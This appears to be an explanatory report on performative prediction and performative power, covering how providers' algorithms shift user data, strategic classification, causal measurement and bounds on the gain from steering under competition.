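# Performative power: how providers shift the data they receive, and what competition does to feature manipulation

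## Predictions that change the data they are judged on

Performative power measures how far the provider of an algorithmic service, such as a map app, a video site or a lender's scoring model, can change the people it serves by changing its algorithm. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) introduced the measure for digital markets, where market boundaries are hard to draw and the usual measures of market power work badly. The idea grew out of a branch of machine learning that studies predictions that change what they predict.

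If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers turn onto it and the road fills up. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in ten US cities in which Google Maps deliberately guided drivers away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city, toward other routes that took about as long. The altered routing ran on alternating days for six months. Fewer than 2% of trips got a different recommendation, yet speeds rose by a median of about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all the segments that gained or lost traffic. Recommendations can also do harm. In the simulations of *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024), vehicles crowded onto fewer roads once many drivers followed an app's recommendations. In both cases, the traffic data that the provider collects next partly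 reflect its own recommendations.

### Learning from data that hold still

Most predictive models come from supervised learning. The provider collects past cases, each with some features (what it knows in advance) and a label (what it wants to predict). For a lender, the features of an applicant might be income, debts and a credit score, and the label is whether the applicant repays. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, a list of numbers written $\theta$, until the predictions fit the labels well. A loss function $\ell$ scores the misfit on a single case $z = (x, y)$, where $x$ stands for the features and $y$ for the label. The average loss over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the cases come is the model's risk:

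$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

All of this assumes that $\mathcal{D}$ does not change. A model that did well on last year's applicants will do well on next year's only if the two groups are alike, which requires that the model itself not change them. That is a safe assumption when classifying galaxies, but it often fails with people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, and the applicant defaults as predicted. Forecasts of hospital readmission can instead prevent the outcome they predict, as when a patient whom the model flags as high-risk gets extra follow-up care and is not readmitted. A simple accuracy check would count the bank's prediction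 as correct and the hospital's as wrong, even though the hospital's model was the one that helped.

Economists studied this problem long before computer scientists did. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the response that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954, which was that a public forecast can still be correct if it accounts for its own effect. Suppose that publishing a forecast $\hat{y}$ of a candidate's vote share leads to an actual share $R(\hat{y})$. A forecast of 0% might rouse sympathizers and bring the candidate 30%, while a forecast of 100% might make supporters complacent and leave the candidate with 60%. The result is above the first forecast and below the second,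 so if $R$ has no jumps, some forecast in between must equal its result. If $R$ is a straight line, that forecast is about 43%.

Such accuracy is a modest achievement. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable. When the bank's forecast of default comes true, for example, the borrower is worse off.

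### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and coauthors formalized this feedback in supervised learning and called it performative prediction. They replaced the fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$ with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the distribution of data that results once the provider deploys it. The map does not specify why the data change. In its basic form, it also depends only on the current model, not on what the provider deployed before.

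With the map in hand, one can ask how a model does on the data that it brings about. This is its performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

The parameters now appear twice, once because the model makes the predictions and once because it shapes the cases. A good model can therefore mean either of two things. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it induces:

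$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

A provider that deploys such a model, collects fresh data and retrains will end up with the same model again. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all, so that no other model would do better on the data which *that other model* would induce:

$$\theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{PR}(\theta)$$

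Stable and optimal models coincide when the data do not react to the model, but they can be arbitrarily far apart when the data do react. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available. In a numerical version, the model is a single number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, deploying $\theta$ puts every data point at $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $\ell = \theta^2/2 - \theta z$. A provider that starts with $\theta = 1$ finds its data at 0.75. The best model for those data is $\theta = 0.75$, but deploying it moves the data to about 0.56, so the next model is 0.56. Further retraining moves the model toward zero, the stable point. But the performative risk is $\theta^2/2 - 0.75\,\theta^2 = -\theta^2/4$, which is highest at zero and lowest at the two ends. Each round of retraining therefore raises the performative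 risk, even though it lowers the loss on the current data.

The loss matters here as much as the reaction. Adding $z^2/2$ to the loss turns it into squared error, $(\theta - z)^2/2$. Retraining follows the same path, because the extra term does not depend on the model when the data is held fixed. But zero is now the best model instead of the worst, and the provider cannot tell from retraining which case it is in. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own opinions confirmed and learn little about whether those opinions would hold up elsewhere.

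A provider can look at its own data to check whether its model is stable, but to know whether the model is optimal, it would need to know what data it would receive under models it has never deployed. It can predict that data with a theory of how people react, or try to measure the reaction.

### A theory of the reaction: strategic classification

Strategic classification assumes that people know the decision rule and adjust to it in their own interest. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) motivates the model with school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor of a child's success at school, but if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books without reading them. In the model, the provider first publishes a classifier, and each person then decides whether to change their features, at a cost, before the provider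 applies it to them. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds.

Take a lender that approves every applicant with a credit score of at least 650. One applicant has a score of 620. She can pay to raise it, say by buying a place on a stranger's well-kept credit card account, and each extra point costs her $10. Getting the loan is worth $500 to her. That amount is her utility of acceptance, written $\gamma$. Reaching 650 costs $300, so she pays and gets the loan. Someone with a score of 590 would have to spend $600 and does nothing; someone at 660 has no reason to spend anything. In symbols, if $f(x')$ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and $c(x_{\text{orig}}, x')$ is the cost of moving from the original features to $x'$, each applicant picks the best response

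$$x_f = \arg\max_{x'}\; \big[\gamma f(x') - c(x_{\text{orig}}, x')\big]$$

Nobody spends more than $\gamma$, and nobody climbs further than the bar.

The applicant's spending has changed her features but not her ability to repay, so her label, whether she will repay, has stayed the same. This is feature manipulation, a costly change of features made to obtain a favorable decision without changing the true label. Paying off a debt might also raise her score, but it could make her a safer borrower, which would change the label too.

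Suppose the lender wants to accept the people whose unaided score is 650 or more. It can anticipate manipulation by raising the bar to 700. Applicants will pay for at most 50 points, so only those who start at 650 or above will meet the new bar, assuming that those who would just break even also pay. The lender then accepts exactly the people it wanted, but an applicant who starts at 660 must spend $400 on a loan that she could get under the old rule without spending anything. Researchers call this kind of cost social burden. In the terms introduced earlier, everyone's best responses together give the distribution map, and the higher bar is performatively optimal for the lender. The best bar is easy to find when there is one score and a constant price per point. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that finding a best classifier is computationally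 intractable in general.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A classifier built to anticipate gaming beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little. However, the gaming followed a cost function that the researchers had assumed. The result therefore supports the method if people react roughly as the theory supposes, but it is not evidence that they do.

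There are reasons to doubt this theory. In the loan example, where the bar is 650, it predicts that everyone between 600 and 649 will move to exactly 650, while nobody at 599 will move. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that such sharp jumps often don't match observed behavior. Some of the theory's conclusions are also fragile. Under natural conditions on the costs, retraining settles on a stable model when everyone is strategic, but no stable model exists if some fraction of people ignore the classifier. The rules that are optimal for the provider under the theory's assumptions also impose the greatest social burden within a broad class of alternative assumptions about how people behave.

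### Measuring the reaction: potential outcomes

Measurement requires no theory of why people react, but it does require comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention, like giving a patient a drug. Statisticians describe the effects of interventions with potential outcomes. Here, the potential outcome $z_f(u)$ is the data that user $u$ would show if the provider took action $f$. A driver on a given Tuesday has one travel time under the usual routing and another under the altered routing, and the causal effect on that driver is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, because the driver makes the trip only once.

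The average effect is easier to estimate. Random assignment to the new action (the treatment) or the existing one (the control) makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average causal effect. If treated drivers average 31 miles an hour and the others 30, the treatment adds about one mile an hour on average, but the comparison doesn't show which drivers it sped up or slowed down.

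This works only if treating one person doesn't affect the others, and on a road network it does. A driver who keeps to the usual road goes faster because other drivers have left it. If Google had assigned individual trips at random, part of the benefit would therefore have reached the control group, and the measured difference would have been too small. Arora and Kreidieh describe a design that avoids most of this problem by switching whole cities between the two routing algorithms on consecutive days and comparing the days.

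A provider that has never experimented may be unable to learn the effect of its predictions from its records. For example, a lender that computes risk estimates from applicants' features by a fixed formula always gives identical applicants the same estimate. If applicants with high estimates default more often, the lender cannot tell from its records how much of the difference is due to the estimate and how much to the features behind it. Under suitable conditions, it can separate the two effects if its predictions include some randomness or come in a few discrete grades.

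### What performative power added

Until 2022, researchers in this field mostly treated the reaction of the data as a difficulty for the learning algorithm, because it had to be weak enough for retraining to stabilize. In *Performative Power*, Hardt and colleagues used the strength of the reaction to learn about the provider. Their measure is, roughly, the largest average change in users' data that a provider could cause by picking another action from a stated set. Morgenstern had already noticed that a monopoly forecast moves events more than one of several competing forecasts does. Similarly, if a rival navigation app wins over half the drivers, each app's predictions reach fewer people and shift less traffic, even though the drivers are as responsive as before. The strength of the reaction thus depends on the provider's market position as well as its users' habits, and one can estimate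 it without first defining the market. Google's experiment gives a sense of what such an estimate would look like, though only as a lower bound, since one mild change to the routing increased speed by 2% and Google Maps could have made far more drastic changes.

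## How performative power is defined

To make performative power exact, Hardt and colleagues start from a set $\mathcal{U}$ of $n$ users and an action set $\mathcal{F}$, which contains the algorithms that the provider could deploy at a given moment. If $d_f(u)$ stands for the distance that action $f$ can be expected to move user $u$, their definition is:

$$P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} d_f(u), \qquad d_f(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

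In the formula, $z(u)$ is the data user $u$ currently shows, and $z_f(u)$ is the same user's potential outcome under action $f$. The function $\mathrm{dist}$ measures the distance between the two. It has to be a metric, so, for example, identical data are at distance zero and the distance between two points is the same in both directions. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, because people do not always react in the same way. Summing over users and dividing by $n$ gives the average distance that one action causes. For a finite set of actions, the supremum is the largest of these averages. For an infinite set, it is their least upper bound, which the averages may approach without any single action reaching it.

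Suppose a video site has three viewers, and the data are the hours each spends on cooking videos per week. The provider has two alternatives to its current algorithm. Action $f_1$ recommends more cooking videos to everyone, while $f_2$ recommends fewer to the heaviest watcher and more to the other two.

| Viewer | Hours now | Hours under $f_1$ | Hours under $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 |
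| Ben | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 or 3, with equal probability | 2 |
| **Average distance from now** | | **1** | **2** |

Under $f_1$, Chloe's distance is either 0 or 2, so its expected value is 1, and the average over the three viewers is also 1. Under $f_2$ the distances are 2, 3 and 1, which average 2. The provider's performative power is therefore 2 hours a week.

The three viewers watch eight hours in total both now and under $f_2$, so an ordinary average treatment effect, the difference between average outcomes, would be zero. The formula for performative power takes distances before it averages, so opposite movements add up instead of canceling, although Hardt and colleagues describe the measure on a conference poster as a "maximum average treatment effect". An experiment that gave $f_2$ to half of a large group of such viewers and compared average hours would find no difference.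 Because the difference in averages can never exceed the average distance, such an experiment can underestimate the average distance but not overestimate it.

### Four choices that fix the meaning

Computing $P$ requires first choosing the users, the data, the distance and the actions. Hardt and colleagues work through these choices for a video service such as YouTube or Twitch. The service predicts how much a channel is worth to each viewer, using watch time as a stand-in for revenue, and recommends channels accordingly. Both creators and viewers react to the recommendations.

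For creators, the data $z(u)$ are features of the content on their channels, such as the length, type and description of the videos. The actions are the prediction functions that the service could deploy. If a new predictor favors long videos, creators who care about their ranking will make longer ones, and $P$ measures how far the service can change what they produce. The right distance depends on the purpose. Hardt and colleagues would tie it to the cost of making content to study the burden on creators, and to harm to viewers to study the effect on the audience. For example, one predictor might lead a creator to film on location, while another might lead her to put misleading titles on videos she would have made anyway. Filming on location changes production costs more, but the misleading titles may well affect viewers more, so the choice of distance can decide which action counts as the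 most powerful.

For viewers, the data are the total hours each spends on a genre (radical content in the original example) across all its channels, and the distance is the absolute difference in hours. The actions are again prediction functions, which affect viewing because viewers tend to watch what the service recommends. Performative power over viewers can be large even when performative power over creators is small. Viewers see new recommendations the same evening, while a creator may need months to change what she films, so performative power also depends on how long after the change one measures it.

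Even for the same viewers, the result depends on which data are recorded. Later in the paper, Hardt and colleagues record the probability that a viewer consumes each item and add up the sizes of the changes in those probabilities. For example, a viewer might pick video A 60% of the time and video B 40% of the time, until a new ranking reverses those probabilities. The distance on this measure is 0.4, but the distance in watch time is zero if both videos belong to the same genre and are equally long.

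*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applies the measure to search engines. Its units are search queries, so someone who searches a hundred times counts a hundred times. The outcome is 1 if the person clicks the result that the engine normally lists first and 0 otherwise, so $P$ cannot exceed 1. In the cooking example $P$ was 2, and it would be 120 if we counted minutes instead of hours. Because the scale of $P$ depends on the outcome chosen, there is no general cutoff above which a provider's performative power is high.

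Their version of the formula also makes the baseline explicit by replacing $z(u)$ with $z_{a_0}(u)$, the outcome under a reference action $a_0$. In the original definition, the reference is whatever the provider does today, but someone investigating a past change could use the algorithm that came before it. Neither baseline is a world without the provider. The loan applicant has already paid to raise her credit score from 620 to the lender's bar of 650, so those 30 points do not count toward $P$. If the action set contained only bars within a point or two of 650, $P$ would be small unless many applicants were close to giving up.

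### What the effect of one action shows

Since $P$ is the largest of the averages, the average for any single action in the set is a lower bound on it. An investigator who had studied only $f_1$ would know that $P$ is at least 1. This makes the measure usable in practice, because investigators don't have to find the most powerful algorithm or try them all. They can deploy an action as an experiment or estimate its effect from existing records. *Causal Inference out of Control* (2023) gives conditions under which records are enough.

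A large effect proves that $P$ is large, but a provider can't use the bound to show that it has little power, because a small effect may only mean that the investigator tried a weak action. To show that $P$ is small, one must bound the effect of every action in the set, including untried ones. Hardt and colleagues derive such upper bounds from a theory of how users behave.

### What the average and the supremum hide

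Suppose a new recommendation rule adds 20 hours a week of radical content for one viewer in a hundred and changes nothing for the rest. The average distance across viewers is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. A rule that adds 15 minutes for everyone has a larger effect by this measure, although most people would worry more about the first rule.

One remedy is to choose a smaller population. Among the affected viewers alone, the first rule has an effect of 20 hours. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the relation between the two populations: if $\mathcal{U}'$ is a part of $\mathcal{U}$ and makes up a share $\alpha$ of it, then

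$$P(\mathcal{U}) \ge \alpha\, P(\mathcal{U}')$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.01, so an average change of 20 hours in the small group guarantees an average of at least 0.2 hours across all users, because the other users' distances cannot be negative. This bound helps an investigator who knows beforehand which group to look at, such as teenagers or new users. Choosing the group afterwards, based on who happened to change most, would make almost any action look powerful. Hardt and colleagues mention that one could base a similar measure on effects that differ between people, but they do not pursue it.

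The supremum also includes actions the provider would never take. If the video site could show its three viewers a blank page, their cooking hours would fall to zero and the average distance would be 8/3, or about 2.7 hours, which is larger than under $f_1$ or $f_2$. Every provider can shut down its service, so if the action set allows this, $P$ is at least as large as the average use of the service, which is a poor measure of the ability to steer anyone.

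The action set therefore has to exclude such actions. In their analysis of display slots, Hardt and colleagues let the provider change an item's score only enough to swap the top two items for every viewer at once. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues likewise consider only conservative rearrangements that a search engine could implement.

Performative power measures how far a provider can move users, whether or not the provider benefits. A change that loses the provider money counts as much as one that earns it, provided that both are in the action set and move users equally far. Some later descriptions are narrower. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) describes performative power as an institution's ability to steer users in directions that benefit the institution.

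### How little does the measure assume?

Hardt and colleagues present the measure as requiring very little knowledge of the market. To estimate the effect of an action, an investigator needs to compare users' data with and without it. She does not need to know how many competitors there are, what they charge, what the provider is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds. The usual measures of market power require more information, such as the provider's marginal cost for the Lerner index and a market boundary for market share. Users may react in very complicated ways, but the investigator can measure the result without describing the process.

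Hardt and colleagues give the example of a regulator that has overlooked a competitor. They argue that performative power would still reflect the competitor's presence and would indicate that the market is more competitive than the regulator thought.

Whether this is right depends on what the data record. Suppose the video site stops recommending cooking videos, and Ben takes his five hours to a rival site. If $z(u)$ counts the cooking videos he watches anywhere, his data have not changed, and the rival has reduced the site's performative power as expected. But if $z(u)$ counts only his hours on this site, as the site's own records do, his data have gone from 5 to 0. Without a rival, he might have stayed for part of that time to watch something else, or he might have searched for cooking videos and kept watching them. In that last case, the rival has increased the measured $P$. To avoid this,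 an investigator has to know that viewers might leave and where they would go, which requires knowledge of the market.

Similarly, when Hardt and colleagues analyze competition between two providers, they restrict the action set to models on which the provider does not lose money. This restriction is reasonable, but applying it requires at least rough knowledge of the provider's costs and revenues. The claim that one can ignore the provider's objective therefore holds for estimating an effect once the action set is given, but not for choosing a realistic action set.

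A more technical difficulty arises when behavior is partly random. Suppose Chloe watches either nothing or two hours in a week, depending on her mood, with equal probability under either algorithm. If her mood would be the same under both algorithms, the distance between her two outcomes is always zero. If her moods under the two are independent, the distance is two hours half of the time, so the expected distance is one hour even though the provider's action has no effect on her. The definition does not specify which to assume, and the question cannot be settled with data, because nobody observes the same person under both algorithms at once. Comparing her average hours or her *probabilities* of watching avoids the problem, because the difference is zero under either assumption. Hardt and colleagues use such probabilities as the data for display slots.

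The researchers behind the measure are open about the freedom it leaves. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call it a family of definitions whose specific meaning each application determines. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that its legal relevance depends on how one applies it, and Hardt and colleagues leave open how best to do so in a given market.### From power to harm

Hardt and colleagues treat a high $P$ as a sign of "potential for harm to users" and a reason to investigate further. They insist that power and harm are different concepts. The two differ because $P$ is based on a distance, which measures the size of a change but not its direction. A rule that leads every viewer to watch two more hours of radical content scores the same as one that leads every viewer to watch two hours less.

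They argue that power indicates harm only if the data are features that matter to users, the distance matches what users gain or lose, and the action set reflects what the provider actually does. They describe the match between power and harm in strategic classification as exact, but the two can still differ. Suppose the lender raises its bar from 650 to 700, and we measure distance by the cost of changing one's score. The applicant who starts at 660 now spends an extra $400, so her distance and her loss are both $400. The applicant who starts at 620 gives up, so her score is 30 points lower than before, a distance of $300. But she loses only $200, because she no longer gets a loan worth $500 to her but saves the $300 she spent to qualify for it.

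Fybish and Susnjak rate each model's strength and impact separately, as low, medium or high. Strength is how much deploying the model changes the data later used to train or evaluate it. Impact is how serious the consequences of that change are, whether good or bad. They rate music recommendation as medium in strength and low in impact. They also rate a model that advises judges on bail as medium in strength, since the judge makes the decision, but high in impact, because people can lose their liberty. They recommend human governance over automatic retraining for every high-impact case, even when strength is low.

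Strength is closer than impact to performative power, but it describes the model in use, whereas $P$ covers everything in the action set. Impact includes a judgment of consequences, which $P$ leaves out. Fybish and Susnjak concede that placing a case in the matrix is subjective, and one of their placements is doubtful. They rate the impact of forecasting a shop's demand as medium because bad forecasts lead to spoiled stock and lost sales. Those losses should not count under their definition, because they come from forecasting errors and not from the forecast's influence on demand.

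The matrix also depends on which data are chosen. Fybish and Susnjak say that a hurricane forecast has negligible performative impact, even if it saves many lives, because it does not change the storm's path. That is true if the data describe the weather, but a forecast that prompts an evacuation greatly changes data on where people are when the storm arrives.

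## Theory: learning about people versus steering them

A provider that can change its users' data may be able to gain from doing so. To separate this gain from the ordinary benefit of better predictions, Hardt and colleagues split the performative risk, a model's average loss on the data that it brings about, into two parts. Let $\phi$ be the model that produced the provider's existing data, and $\theta$ a model that it might deploy next:

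$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]}_{\text{steering}}$$

The equation always holds because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity. The first part is the new model's loss on the existing data, which the provider can reduce by learning, meaning fitting those data better. The second part is the change in loss caused by people's reaction to the new model. The provider can reduce this part by steering, meaning choosing a model that moves people toward data on which the model does well.

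Ex-ante optimization minimizes the first part alone, and its solution is the model that ordinary supervised learning would pick:

$$\theta_{SL} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$$

Ex-post optimization minimizes the sum of the two parts, so its solution is the performatively optimal model $\theta_{PO}$. A provider can minimize the first part with its existing records, but to minimize the second it needs a theory or a measurement of how people react.

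Hardt and colleagues therefore count A/B testing, in which a provider tries different versions on different users, as a form of ex-post optimization. A video site can thus steer its viewers without anyone intending it. The site will keep the version that people watch the most, whether it matches their existing tastes better or does more to change them. Steering can also make people more predictable. For example, a site could reward creators for making similar videos every week so that it can forecast their audiences more accurately.

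### A worked example

In an example made up for this report, a video site forecasts how many hours people will watch in an evening, using a single forecast $\theta$ between 0 and 2 for everyone. The site lines up more videos when the forecast is higher, so people watch $z = 1 + 0.2\,\theta$ hours. The site's loss is $(z-\theta)^2 - z$. The squared term penalizes inaccurate forecasts, and the $-z$ term rewards viewing because the site sells advertising.

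Suppose the site starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains. People watch for 1 hour, so the next forecast is 1. They then watch for 1.2 hours, the next forecast is 1.2, and the process settles at 1.25, where the forecast matches the viewing. The ex-post optimum is a little higher, at about 1.41. Here are the two parts of the performative risk for three forecasts, if the existing data come from a forecast of 1.25:

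| Forecast | Hours watched | Learning part | Steering part | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.250 | 0 | −1.250 |
| 1.41 | 1.28 | −1.226 | −0.040 | −1.266 |
| 2 | 1.40 | −0.688 | −0.352 | −1.040 |

Moving the forecast from 1.25 to 1.41 worsens the fit to the existing data by 0.024 but gains 0.040 from the viewers' reaction, so the net gain from steering is about 0.016. A forecast of 2 would steer viewers further, but it would be so inaccurate that the site would do worse overall.

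Ex-ante optimization also changed the viewers. Their evening viewing rose from 1 hour to 1.25 hours, even though the site only fit its forecast to the latest data. Unlike an ex-post optimizer, an ex-ante optimizer does not account for its effect on people when it chooses a model.

### Performative power limits the gain from steering

Hardt and colleagues proved that a provider with little performative power cannot gain much from ex-post optimization. Their Proposition 1 is:

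$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{SL}) \le \mathrm{PR}(\theta_{PO}) + 4LP$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data, the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The action set for $P$ contains every model the provider could choose, and the data include both features and labels.

The proof first shows that any two distributions the provider can bring about are within $2P$ of each other in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving each user's current data to that user's data under $\theta$ turns the current distribution into the one under $\theta$. By the definition of performative power, the average distance moved is at most $P$. Any reachable distribution can be turned into any other by going through the current one, for a total of at most $2P$.

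The rest of the proof compares losses in three steps:

1. Evaluate $\theta_{SL}$ on the data that it brings about, and then on the old data. The model is the same and the two distributions are within $2P$, so the two losses differ by at most $2LP$.
2. On the old data, $\theta_{SL}$ does at least as well as $\theta_{PO}$, because ex-ante optimization chose it for those data.
3. Evaluate $\theta_{PO}$ on the old data, and then on the data that it brings about. These losses also differ by at most $2LP$.

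Adding up the differences gives a bound of $4LP$. If the old data come from the model currently in use, each distance is at most $P$ instead of $2P$, so the bound becomes $2LP$.

In the video example, the site's performative power starting from a forecast of 1.25 is 0.25 hours, because a forecast of 0 would cut viewing from 1.25 hours to 1, while a forecast of 2 would raise it by only 0.15. The loss changes by at most 3 per hour of viewing, so $L = 3$ and the bound is $4 \times 3 \times 0.25 = 3$. The actual gain was 0.016. The bound is useless here because even the worst forecast, 0, has a performative risk only about 1.27 above the best.

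The bound is loose because it multiplies the largest possible movement of the data by the steepest possible change in the loss, and neither occurs near the optimum. The site would never want to forecast 0. If we limit the action set to forecasts between 1 and 1.5, $P$ falls to 0.05, $L$ to 1.6 and the bound to 0.32, but the gain from steering doesn't change. The bound also shrinks if viewers respond less. With the full range of forecasts but only a tenth of the response, so that $z = 1 + 0.02\,\theta$, the bound is about 0.24 and the actual gain about 0.0001.

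Low performative power therefore rules out large gains from steering, but high performative power does not guarantee them. If the site cared only about accuracy, its loss would be $(z-\theta)^2$. Its power over viewers would not change, but a forecast of 1.25 would already be perfect, so steering would gain nothing. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, similarly proved that in a linear model where several forecasters influence one outcome, stable models are also optimal, however strong the influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also note that the bound need not be tight for every loss.

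The bound is consistent with the finding by Miller and colleagues that a stable model can be worse than the optimal one by an arbitrarily large amount. The gap in their example grows only as the range of available models widens, which also increases performative power. In the numerical version given earlier, where the data are at $0.75\,\theta$ and the loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$, widening the range from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-10, 10]$ raises the gap from 0.25 to 25. It also raises $P$ at the stable point from 0.75 to 7.5 and $L$ from 1 to 10, so the bound rises from 3 to 300.

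### Distance between the two models

Hardt and colleagues also bound how far apart the two models themselves can be. Suppose the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some amount $\mu$. Then:

$$\|\theta_{SL} - \theta_{PO}\| \le \sqrt{\frac{8LP}{\mu}}$$

With $\mu = 2$ in the video example, the right-hand side is about 1.73, while the two forecasts are only 0.16 apart.

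An older result by Perdomo and coauthors gives a better bound in this case. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) states it as a distance of at most $2L\varepsilon/\mu$ between a stable and an optimal model. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. For the video site, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the bound is 0.6. But using the older bound requires knowing the parameters, which outsiders rarely can, whereas performative power refers only to users' data.

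### Taking the data as given

Hardt and colleagues compare ex-ante optimization to being a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. A wheat farmer who sells twice as much gets the same price per bushel, and so can only decide how much to grow at that price. Similarly, a provider with no performative power can only fit its model to the data it finds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a provider with positive performative power to a price maker, which can gain by changing the conditions it faces.

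The analogy describes what a provider can do, not necessarily what it does. A powerful provider can still retrain on past data as if it had no influence, as the video site did on its way to 1.25. So a provider's use of ordinary supervised learning is not evidence that it lacks power.

Proposition 1 is also hard to apply to real providers. Ruling out gains from steering requires an upper bound on $P$, but experiments on single actions give only lower bounds. However, $LP$ is easier to interpret than $P$ alone, because it does not depend on the units of the data. Switching from hours to minutes multiplies $P$ by 60 but divides $L$ by 60, so the product stays in the units of the provider's loss.

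Proposition 1 also simplifies by assuming that the provider knows the exact distribution of its past data, whereas real providers have only a sample. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the sample, the wider population or both react to the predictions. In one example, a job center predicts who is at risk of long-term unemployment and offers those people training, which helps them find work. The paper uses German labor market records from 1975 to 2017 to illustrate a trade-off, in which assigning more people to training weakens the guarantee on how well the job center's model will carry over from the sample to the population. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a weaker one does not mean that the model did worse. Still, the result suggests a drawback of steering that Proposition 1 leaves out, because a provider that changes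 people a great deal may have less reliable data about them.

### Several providers at once

Most providers share their users with others, so the data that one receives depend partly on its rivals' models. Hardt and colleagues consider $C$ providers that all use ex-post optimization. The providers' models form a Nash equilibrium if no provider can lower its loss by changing only its own model, where the loss is measured on the data that would result from the change.

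Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of data at the equilibrium, and let $\theta^i$, $\ell_i$ and $P_i$ be provider $i$'s model, loss and performative power. Proposition 2 is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}[\ell_i(\theta^i; z)] \le \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}[\ell_i(\theta; z)] + LP_i$$

In equilibrium, each provider's model is within $LP_i$ of the best possible model for the data that all providers' models jointly produce. Suppose a provider switched to the best model for the current data. The switch would move the data by at most $P_i$, which could reduce the improvement by at most $LP_i$. If the improvement were larger than $LP_i$, the provider would gain from switching, so the models would not be in equilibrium.

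When every $P_i$ is close to zero, the providers behave almost as if they faced a fixed population. No provider can shift the population much on its own, but all of them together may still be able to shift it substantially.

### The mixture economy

To see how power changes with the number of providers, Hardt and colleagues define a mixture economy. All providers have the same loss function, and each user picks one of the $C$ providers at random, with equal probability. If one provider changes its model to $\theta$, a user's data therefore change only if the user happens to be with that provider:

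$$z_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} z_\theta^{\text{mono}}(u) & \text{with probability } 1/C \\ z(u) & \text{with probability } 1 - 1/C \end{cases}$$

Here $z_\theta^{\text{mono}}(u)$ is the data user $u$ would show if a monopoly deployed $\theta$. If the monopoly would have performative power $P$, each of the $C$ providers has at most $P/C$. In a symmetric equilibrium, all providers deploy the same model, and by Proposition 2 that model is within $LP/C$ of the best model for the current data.

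As $C$ grows, this gap goes to zero, and by Corollary 3 a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point of the monopoly's distribution map. Providers that all try to steer end up where a single provider would if it retrained until its model stopped changing. In a mixture economy version of the video example, the equilibrium forecast is 1.41 with one provider, 1.32 with two and 1.26 with ten, and it approaches 1.25 as more enter.

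Power falls here only because each provider reaches a smaller share of the population. Users don't switch providers in response to anything a provider does, even if it makes its service much worse. In the model of two competing providers discussed later, by contrast, power falls to zero because users would leave.

Dilution also requires each provider's loss to cover all users, including those of its rivals. That is reasonable for some services, such as the mapping apps in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022), which forecast travel times on the same roads. Every app must predict the same traffic, and each app's recommendations affect only part of it. But a video site earns nothing from the hours people spend on a rival site. If each site's loss covered only its own viewers, and viewers never switched, each site would face the monopoly's problem on a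 smaller scale and would forecast 1.41 however many rivals it had.

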